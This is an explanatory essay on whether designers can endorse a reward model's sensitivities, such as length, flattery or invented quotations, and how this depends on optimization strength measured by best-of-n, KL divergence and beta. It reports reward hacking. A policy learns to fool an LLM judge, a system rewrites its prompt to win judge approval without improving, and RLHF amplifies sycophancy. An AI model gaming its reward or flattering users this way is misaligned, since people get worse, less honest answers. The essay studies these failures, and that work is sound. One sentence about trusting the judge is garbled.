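# Whether endorsing a reward model's feature depends on how hard the reward is optimized

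## Reward models, their features and what it means to endorse one

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number predicting how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these numbers to steer what their models write. The score depends on many properties of the answer. People care about some of these for their own sake, such as correctness. Others, like length, tone or the use of bullet points, are only loosely correlated with quality.

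Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to an answer's score for each extra hundred words and subtracts a full point for a factual mistake. A company first uses it to choose among four drafts of a chatbot's answer to a question. The drafts run from 150 to 250 words, so length can separate their scores by at most 0.1 and decides the choice only when the drafts are otherwise nearly tied. In a near tie, the longer draft may well be more informative. The company then trains the chatbot for thousands of steps to raise the scores of its answers, with no limit on their length. If the answers grow to 1,500 words, each gains 1.25 points over a 250-word answer, which is more than it would lose for a factual mistake.

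The reward model is the same in both cases, down to the last parameter. Should its designers approve of the bonus for length?

### How developers fit a reward model and use it

Hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The standard recipe, as laid out by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from that ability. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to give the marked answer the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

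P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

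The fitting procedure has no access to the annotators' reasons, so anything in the text that helps predict a choice can affect the score, whether or not it was why the annotator chose. If people pick thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, then length predicts the choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Where only one of the two answers used a list format, annotators had picked that one 65.5% of the time. The lists may have been clearer, or better answers may have happened to come as lists, and the labels alone cannot show which.

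A fitted reward model can be used in several ways, two of which matter here. The policy is the model that writes the answers, and the reference policy is that model before any training on the reward. In best-of-n, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The company with four drafts was using best-of-n with n = 4. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so every answer a user receives is one the reference policy wrote unaided.

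Reinforcement learning does change the policy. It writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the policy's parameters to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The altered policy then writes the next batch. After enough rounds it may regularly produce text that the reference policy would almost never have written. To limit the drift, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

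training signal = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

In this expression, x is the prompt and y is the answer. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often writes things that the reference policy was very unlikely to write. The number λ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The lower it is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward. Researchers also usually use KL divergence to compare how far best-of-n and reinforcement learning have shifted the outputs.

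### Measuring what a reward responds to

A feature is any property of an answer that one can describe, whether it is present or absent or varies by degree. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature can easily mislead us about whether a reward model responds to it, because answers with bullet points, for example, may differ from answers without them in many other ways. *RATE* (2024), which estimates a feature's effect by having a language model rewrite answers, found substantial bias in such comparisons on real reward models.

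Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, also work with rewriting. They take an answer and have a language model add the feature with as few other changes as possible, keeping the approximate length, style and tone. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The reward model scores both, and the average difference over many prompts and answers is what they call the bias strength:

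R(A) = average of [score with feature A − score without feature A]

A reward model's sensitivity to a feature is how much the score changes when the feature changes and the rest of the answer stays the same.

A positive R(A) can be desirable, as it would be for correctness, so Wang and colleagues add a second quantity, J(A). The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a judge and picks the better answer in each pair, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature. A feature counts as a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, which means that adding the feature raises the score but usually makes the answer worse in the judge's view.

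Earlier work had mostly tested features that researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues also automated the search for candidate features. They wrote down twenty topics, had a language model generate prompts for each, and sampled answers from six open models. They then gave another language model the answers ranked by reward, and it proposed features that might explain the ranking. They inverted the scores it was given so that it would look for defects in the answers that had in fact scored well. Over several rounds, the pipeline measured each proposal, discarded the weak ones and generated variants of the rest.

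The target was Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with open weights. The search ended with 17 candidates from seven of the twenty topics. Three language models produced the rewrites for the final test, and an effect counted only if it appeared with at least two of them. Ten candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the 17, with one number for each rewriter.

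| Feature added to the answer | Kind of prompt | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Quotation credited to a named official or agency, without citation | Plausible but made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy beliefs | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
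| The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Long bullets in place of short, punchy lines | Ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 |

The first three rows are among the ten. "Hope this helps!" raised the reward without making the judge's assessment worse, and the effect of the long bullets on the reward was too inconsistent to count.

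Triple spaces are the oddest finding. The judge almost never chose the version with them, and 0.0% of the sampled answers to the political prompts contained them. Their effect on the reward also changes sign between topics. It was +2.37 when people sought support for a conspiracy theory and −3.68 when they were drafting a workplace email. The average was above zero in thirteen topics and below zero in seven. It would therefore be wrong to say without qualification that this reward model gives triple spaces a higher score, because a sensitivity is a property of a reward model and a set of prompts together.

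A separate case study examined hallucinated content, or invented details presented as fact. The rewriters also had to preserve whether the answer complied with the request or refused it, so that a change in compliance could not explain a change in reward. Adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would choose the embellished answer, but the judge chose it in only 15.6% of pairs.

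The measured effect of long bullets depends a good deal on who lengthens them. In the last row of the table, one rewriter's long bullets raised the score by more than six points and another's by about a quarter of a point. The results also include any general effect of machine rewriting, because most sampled answers lacked the feature to begin with and Wang and colleagues compared the original with a single rewrite. *RATE* rewrites twice and compares the two rewritten versions, which should cancel much of that effect. In the method's favor, a language model graded the pairs for how cleanly they isolated the feature and gave the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10.

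The judge is the weaker link, I-should-trust-it or not being exactly what the test takes for granted.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected preferences from people as well as models, taking the majority human verdict on 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five features. Reward models favoured the padded answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority, which supports the complaint against reward models. They chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it in around 75 to 85% of pairs. Those judges were older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may not apply to it. But a judge with the same preference would push J(A) above 0.5, and flattery would pass the test.

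The test does not take into account how strongly anyone will optimize the reward. R(A) is an average over answers from a fixed mix of models, and J(A) compares two finished answers. Neither includes the n of best-of-n, λ or the number of training steps, so a reward model gets the same result whether it will be used to pick among four drafts or to guide a long training run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they note that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because text with the feature can be very far from anything the reference policy writes. They search for such biases anyway because it is hard to predict which ones will surface during optimization. *RATE* has the same limitation and acknowledges in its conclusion that the link between a measured sensitivity and the behaviour of a trained model is unclear.

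### What it means to endorse a sensitivity

Endorsing a sensitivity means accepting, on reflection and knowing the relevant facts, that the reward should respond to the feature in the direction and by the amount that it does. A designer could easily accept a bonus of 0.1 per hundred words but reject a bonus of 1.0, even though both have the same sign.

A designer who endorses a feature accepts that the reward depends on it, which is different from liking the feature in an answer. "Hope this helps!" shows the difference. The judge was exactly indifferent to the phrase, and few users would mind it at the end of a piece of debugging advice, yet the reward model adds nearly a full point for it. A designer who doesn't mind the phrase might still object to rewarding it, since a policy that can gain a point this way has less incentive to gain it by finding the bug. Conversely, an editor who finds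 long answers tiresome could accept a small bonus for length when choosing among drafts, because the longer draft more often contains the step that the others left out. J(A) records a liking for outputs, so it is fairly indirect evidence about endorsement.

Endorsement also differs from a designer's current stated opinion. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates the things an AI system might be aligned with, including a person's instructions and expressed intentions, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. In the version of his list that *Position* (2024) sets out, one option is informed preferences, under which the system does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". Endorsement applies that standard to a reward. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that observed choices fall short of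 it because people choose while misinformed, choose things that harm them, and adapt their preferences to what they are used to. An annotator who picks the longer answer has therefore revealed a preference without endorsing anything. Nor has a designer endorsed a feature by approving "rewards thoroughness" without having seen a padded answer that scores well.

Nobody can look up an informed verdict, so researchers use stand-ins, most of which are verdicts on the feature alone. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) sorts features in advance into "target" features, which express desired values, and undesired "spoiler" features, then estimates how strongly a reward model rewards each. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the verdict into the reward. It fits a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of named behaviours, using preferences from a language model guided by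 the written constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A second version constrains the signs so that desirable behaviours can never lower the score and undesirable ones can never raise it, but the size of each weight still depends on the data.

The definition of endorsement does not specify which facts are relevant, and whether such a verdict can be complete depends on whether they include the intended use. If they do, the company in the opening example can consistently accept the length bonus for choosing among four drafts and refuse it for the training run, because these are two separate questions. If the verdict must instead apply to the reward model as it stands, the company must give a single answer without knowing who will use the scores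 or how hard they will optimize for them.

### Four features, with and without knowledge of the use

Designers can endorse a reward model's sensitivity to correctness without knowing how the model will be used, provided that correctness is really what moves the score. If two answers differ only in that one states the right dose of a medicine and the other a wrong one, designers will want the right one to score higher whatever n is, and stronger optimization of that sensitivity should only bring more correct answers. But a reward model reads text and has no independent access to the truth, so it may be responding to signs of correctness instead. For example, a quotation from a named official looks like evidence, and Skywork-V2-8B scored responses more than a point higher for such quotations even when the rewriter had made them up. The forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs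 generalize better* lists "apparent success" with verbosity and sycophancy among the spurious features that a reward should ignore, in contrast to honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

An informed designer would just as quickly reject a feature that rewards triple spaces, because they carry no information about quality. How the reward is used affects only how much harm the flaw does. If the reward is used to choose among four drafts from models that almost never write triple spaces, the flaw will almost never change the choice. The designer may reasonably leave it alone and work on other flaws. But this is tolerating the feature, not endorsing it, and it may no longer be reasonable once the reward is used for something else.

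Sensitivity to length is hard even to define, because nobody can lengthen an answer without changing something else. The added words either say something or say nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues added redundant words, and people mostly disliked the result. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that part of the link between length and reward is genuine. Scores rise with length when the extra text carries information, and for one untreated reward model the rise flattened out beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which is consistent with each further token adding less. The paper also cites work in which a crude penalty on length made a model under training perform worse. A designer who rejects every response to length therefore loses real information about quality, and one who accepts the response rewards some padding. Which loss is bigger depends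 on the answers being scored and on how much the policy can lengthen them, so it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether to endorse this sensitivity without knowing how the reward will be used.

Most people would reject a reward for flattery without hesitation, but reward models do reward it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts in which the user states a misconception and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer higher, then added a line in which the user suggests a wrong one. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the model switched to scoring the user's wrong answer higher in between 11.7% and 86.9% of cases. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the rate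 was 51.0% on school mathematics and 23.9% on a broad test of knowledge.

Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, though. *One Bias After Another* also counts the cases in which a user's correct suggestion fixes a reward model's error. *BiasReducer* (2026) has its auditing model flag flattery or extra length only where the user's request does not warrant it. On that view, whether to endorse a feature depends on the prompt and not on the strength of optimization. A reward for agreeing with a false claim is bad whether it is optimized at n = 4 or for ten thousand steps.

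Mere warmth is harder to judge. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering version of an answer about as often as the plain one, so a kind word in a single reply seems to do little harm. Lambert describes how far the same tendency can go, using an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. A designer could accept a small bonus for warmth when picking among drafts and still reject that reply, so whether to endorse this part of flattery may depend on how the reward is used as much as it does for length.

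## How the strength of optimization is measured

The company's training run clearly optimizes the reward model's scores harder than its choice among four drafts did, but saying how much harder requires a common measure. Optimization strength is how much the reward can change which outputs the system produces. At zero strength, the scores have no influence, and users receive whatever the reference policy writes.

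Optimization strength is separate from capability, since a weak model can be heavily optimized and a very capable one isn't optimized at all if nobody scores its answers. Training time is also a poor guide. With a heavy penalty on movement, a policy settles near its starting point however long the run continues, while a light penalty and a high learning rate can carry it a long way in a few hundred steps. Outputs can also shift for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as users asking about different things. And strong optimization doesn't always produce unfamiliar text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can exploit an error close to its starting point by making an already common kind of bad answer more common.

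### From a number of drafts to a distance

For best-of-n the obvious measure is n, but n means nothing for a training run. KL divergence applies to both. It is an average, over the outputs that the new policy writes, of how much more probable each has become:

KL = average of log [probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At one nat, a typical output of the trained model is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before training. Lambert notes that developers estimate the divergence by sampling text from the trained model and computing its probability under the reference policy.

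Best-of-n has a simple formula for it. Rank every answer the reference policy might write by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n drafts lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore how much more likely best-of-n is to return an answer of that rank. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. So:

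KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL in nats | Average rank of the winner | Ceiling for a feature found in 1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column is the chance that at least one of the n drafts has the feature. Best-of-n can't return a draft with the feature more often than that, even if the reward depends only on that feature.

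Researchers long treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Even if best-of-n sampling always gives the favored output, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula is nearly right when the n drafts are unlikely to contain duplicates, so it should work well for answers of several paragraphs and badly for multiple choice.

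### The penalty coefficient and the scale of the reward

In reinforcement learning the penalty coefficient, written λ above but β in most papers, takes the place of n. If training reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the resulting policy would be:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this to show that optimization multiplies the odds between any two outputs by exp(difference in reward / β). For example, the reference policy might be equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ only because one is a hundred words longer and earns the bonus of 0.1 points per hundred words. Optimization then makes the longer answer 1.1 times as likely as the shorter at β = 1, 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01.

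Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A designer who knows that a reward model adds 0.1 points per hundred words therefore can't predict how a trained policy will behave without also knowing β. The scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the same draft on top. In best-of-n, the length bonus matters only relative to the other differences in score between the drafts.

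The same ambiguity affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on annotators' comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the β in DPO's formula is the KL coefficient divided by the noise in the annotators' choices. Two teams who both report β = 0.1 have therefore used the same KL coefficient only if their annotators were equally noisy. Readers also have to check whether a large β means weak or strong optimization. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, it means strong optimization because β multiplies the reward.

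*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites recent models whose developers dropped the penalty, setting its coefficient β to zero, for tasks with rule-based rewards such as mathematics. The formula then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Real runs stop long before that, because β only determines where training would end up, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it gets.

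Training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce different results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as a single run with β divided by i, but no value of β they tried matched the results with resets. With a one-billion-parameter model, the summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time under an ordinary penalty and 78.1% with resets.

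### The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Most work on this subject starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Measuring true quality at many optimization strengths would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to define true quality instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

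The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the initial return on optimization and b is how quickly that return declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The form therefore predicted results beyond the data used to choose it, though it is still a fit to one family of models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*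 (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the peak the hacking threshold, and its theory also allows curves that have none.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

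KL was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. Each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Some of that change in the policy didn't improve the reward. The two methods looked more similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

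Reinforcement learning can reach a far larger KL than best-of-n can in practice. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports reinforcement learning runs in which the gold score collapsed only beyond roughly 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10²² drafts per question to reach even 50 nats.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The square-root shape of the early gains has held up, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a reason for it. In their model, true quality varies from answer to answer like a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the policy knows about quality only through M comparisons. The average gain is then at most:

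σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point more KL can buy more quality. Beyond about log(pM), the comparisons don't contain enough information to direct any further movement, and the policy risks chasing the proxy's errors. So the same KL can be moderate for a reward model trained on plenty of data and excessive for one trained on little.

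They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and n up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the safer conclusion is that returns to data are very slow. The results were the same for best-of-n and for an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights the reference policy's samples by exp(r/β). Khalaf and colleagues find in theory that best-of-n with n drawn at random from a Poisson distribution comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy at the same average reward. The gap that Gao and colleagues saw between the methods therefore probably comes from how training moves a policy rather than from the penalized objective.

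The finding on policy size looks less secure. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, with rewards from language models that compared pairs of stories. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. That would suggest that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the peaks are given in training steps rather than nats, and larger policies did better with judges that gave a verdict straight away. In a separate test of five penalty coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, so those runs had not reached the strength at which more optimization lowers the rating.

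Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping early, but warned that this might depend on their settings. It seems to, because in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on general instructions, all of which used early stopping, a policy of 3 billion parameters won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one. On school mathematics, the value of the penalty depended on the reward. When a rule-based check graded the answers, the penalty cut a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a language model judged them, a somewhat larger policy trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 55.5% with the penalty.

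### How a small total can hide a large change in one feature

KL adds up every change in what a policy writes, and a small total can consist almost entirely of one change. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers open with a compliment, and training raises this to half while leaving everything else about the complimentary and the plain answers as it was. The KL is:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats

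The training run's total KL divergence is less than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, which could not have brought compliments above 14.9% of answers. Someone who looked only at the total would mistake the training run for the milder intervention.

Wahi gives an even smaller example, with three equally likely outputs of equal true quality, where the proxy overrates the second. One policy moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the starting distribution. Another moves to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first policy's divergence is about twenty times as large, yet it produces the overrated output less often than before, while the second produces it more often. A large KL divergence also doesn't prove that a policy is bad. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports good policies at large KL, trained against a reward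 model built to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

What a designer worried about compliments needs is the change in compliments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives it for the ideal penalized policy. Let g be any measurable behavior, such as 1 for an answer with a compliment and 0 for one without. In the notation used here:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

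Both the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's own answers. When β is large, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so the behavior shifts in proportion to its covariance with reward across ordinary answers. When β is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on how common the behavior is among those. A feature can therefore barely change at one optimization strength and dominate at another, and no single number for the whole policy will reveal this. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point that KL penalties and early stopping cap the total gain without separating a policy that earned its reward from one that exploited a flaw. It proposes scoring several dimensions of preference separately and tightening the penalty when one starts to dominate.

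### What a description of a regime has to include

A regime is the method, strength, reference policy and prompts with which a reward is used. For the company's four drafts, the regime is best-of-n with n = 4, applied to the current chatbot's answers to customers' questions. For the training run, "β = 0.05" is incomplete without the scale of the scores, the algorithm, the learning rate and the stopping rule. The KL reached is also worth reporting, as are the policy from which it was measured and the change in any feature whose endorsement is in question. Describing a regime does not ensure that the reward model will be used only within it.

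Optimization may also involve no training and no selection. Wahi describes a system that automatically revised its own prompt to increase how often a judge passed its explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system got no better at identifying defects. Limiting the number of edits would not have bounded the KL, since one line of instructions can change almost every answer.

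Developers also often repeat the whole cycle, collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models and found that overoptimization decreased with each round but never disappeared. It worked best to keep the comparisons from all earlier rounds and to restart the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor recovered poorly.

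For repeated rounds, the description must also give the number of rounds, the data carried over between them and the policy from which each round starts. The starting policy changes what the KL figures mean. If each round starts from the previous round's final policy and the square roots of the KL divergences add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed, four rounds of 10 nats each leave the final policy 160 nats from the original.

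## How a feature that weakly tracks quality can turn harmful

Given a scale for optimization strength, we can ask where on it the company's length bonus stops helping. Failures of this kind are examples of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

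*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds, expanding on an earlier proposal by Garrabrant. Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Extremal failure comes from pushing the measure outside the range in which anyone checked it. Causal failure comes from interfering with whatever made the measure informative, and adversarial failure comes from other people trying to exploit it. A reward for length can fail in all four ways, but noise alone doesn't usually make a helpful bonus harmful.

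### Noise wastes optimization but keeps the sign

Some answers are long because they contain more, and others because they ramble. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between them adds noise to every score. When the company keeps the highest-scoring draft, it selects for both quality and lucky noise, so the score usually overstates the draft's quality. This is regressional failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

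Gao and colleagues work out the cost for the case where true quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of reward score then brings, on average, this many points of true quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When true quality and noise have equal variances, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality. That share stays the same as the score climbs, so true quality keeps rising however hard one optimizes. In the experiments, gold scores rose and then fell, which indicates that something other than well-behaved noise was involved.

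The same reasoning applies to a single feature. Let λ now be 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger optimization (the first formula for the training signal used λ for the penalty itself). The ideal penalized policy then weights each output by exp(λ · reward). Suppose that a feature f follows a standard normal distribution across the reference policy's answers, and that the reward contains a term c·f and true quality a term b·f. The weighting shifts the distribution of f by cλ without changing its width, so the feature changes average quality by b·c·λ. This change has the same sign at every λ. If b is zero, the feature doesn't change average quality, but the weighting still moves the policy c²λ²/2 nats from the reference.

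One might worry that a feature with a small real benefit could become a bad use of KL at high strength. It doesn't. If the rest of quality, q, also follows a standard normal distribution and the reward is q + c·f, a policy that moves K nats gains

√(2K) · (1 + bc) / √(1 + c²)

and a policy trained on q alone gains √(2K). The ratio between them doesn't contain K. With b = 0.3, a bonus of c = 0.3 gives 4.4% more quality than no bonus, and an exaggerated bonus of c = 1 gives 8% less, at one nat and at a hundred nats alike. A designer who tested either bonus with a few drafts would get a verdict that remained correct for a long training run.

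These conclusions depend on the bell-curve assumption. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), noise alone can make further optimization useless or harmful if the reward's errors have heavier tails than true quality does.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind isn't really Goodhart's law. Its example is height in basketball. The tallest player is rarely the best, but if taller people are better on average all the way up, then height is as good a measure at the top of the range as in the middle. The post has a point about the name, and this matters for endorsement because a designer who accepts a noisy feature for choosing among four drafts has no reason to reject it when the reward is optimized harder, if noise is the only problem.

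### Length outside the range where anyone checked it

Extremal failure can turn a feature worth endorsing into a harmful one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In one, which they call model insufficiency, someone fits a simple relationship to a limited range of cases, where the omitted terms are too small to notice. Selection then moves outcomes to where those terms matter. If the company's annotators only ever compared drafts of 150 to 250 words, a straight line might describe the link between length and quality very well, and the reward model's training data would contain no evidence that the relationship curves outside that range.

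Real data show such a bend. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images and sorts each model's answers into five equal groups by length. When the model received all its evidence at once, accuracy from the shortest group to the longest was 55.8%, 57.7%, 58.9%, 54.4% and 40.8%. A reward fitted only to the three shortest groups would favor longer answers. When the same evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell from the start, from 49.3% to 41.0%, so a length bonus would have been wrong even in the normal range. The answers compared here happened to differ in length, and hard questions may lead to answers that are both long and wrong, which could partly explain the drop in the last group.

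The other way is a change in regime, where the relationship between the feature and quality changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. For a language model, the obvious boundary is the generation limit, the maximum number of tokens it may write, because an answer that reaches the limit is cut off even if it is unfinished. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy made of surface features such as citations, legal vocabulary and length. The answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the limit. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. Training reached the edge of the feature's range, but quality didn't fall, so the run is an example of wasted optimization rather than reversal.

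Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their gold scores to extremal failure, and use answer length as an example. They mention in passing that policies in other experiments in the same setting wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Length without its usual cause

Length can also fail as a measure of quality within the normal range. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had models write answers at several intended levels of quality and asked people to compare them. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the longer answer was also the one written to be better. The human judges picked the answer written to be better only 66.9% of the time, so a program that always picked the longer answer would have been far more accurate. A reward model trained to predict quality on data like these could do very well by learning to favor length.

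Answer length can correlate with quality without causing it. If thoroughness produces both, a policy that pads its answers makes them longer but no more thorough. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. They also describe interventions on a step between the goal and the measure. For instance, the number of headings in an answer may depend on how much there is to say, and more headings may make the answer longer. If a policy learns to write six headings every time, the number of headings no longer reflects how much there is to say.

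Selecting among existing answers does not cause this kind of failure. In best-of-n, the reference policy writes every draft, so a longer draft is still more likely to be thorough. Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers in other ways, such as padding. The bonus might therefore fail when the company switches from choosing drafts to training, even if the KL is the same. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the ideal penalized policy also only reweights answers that the reference policy could have written, but it can make rare padded ones common.

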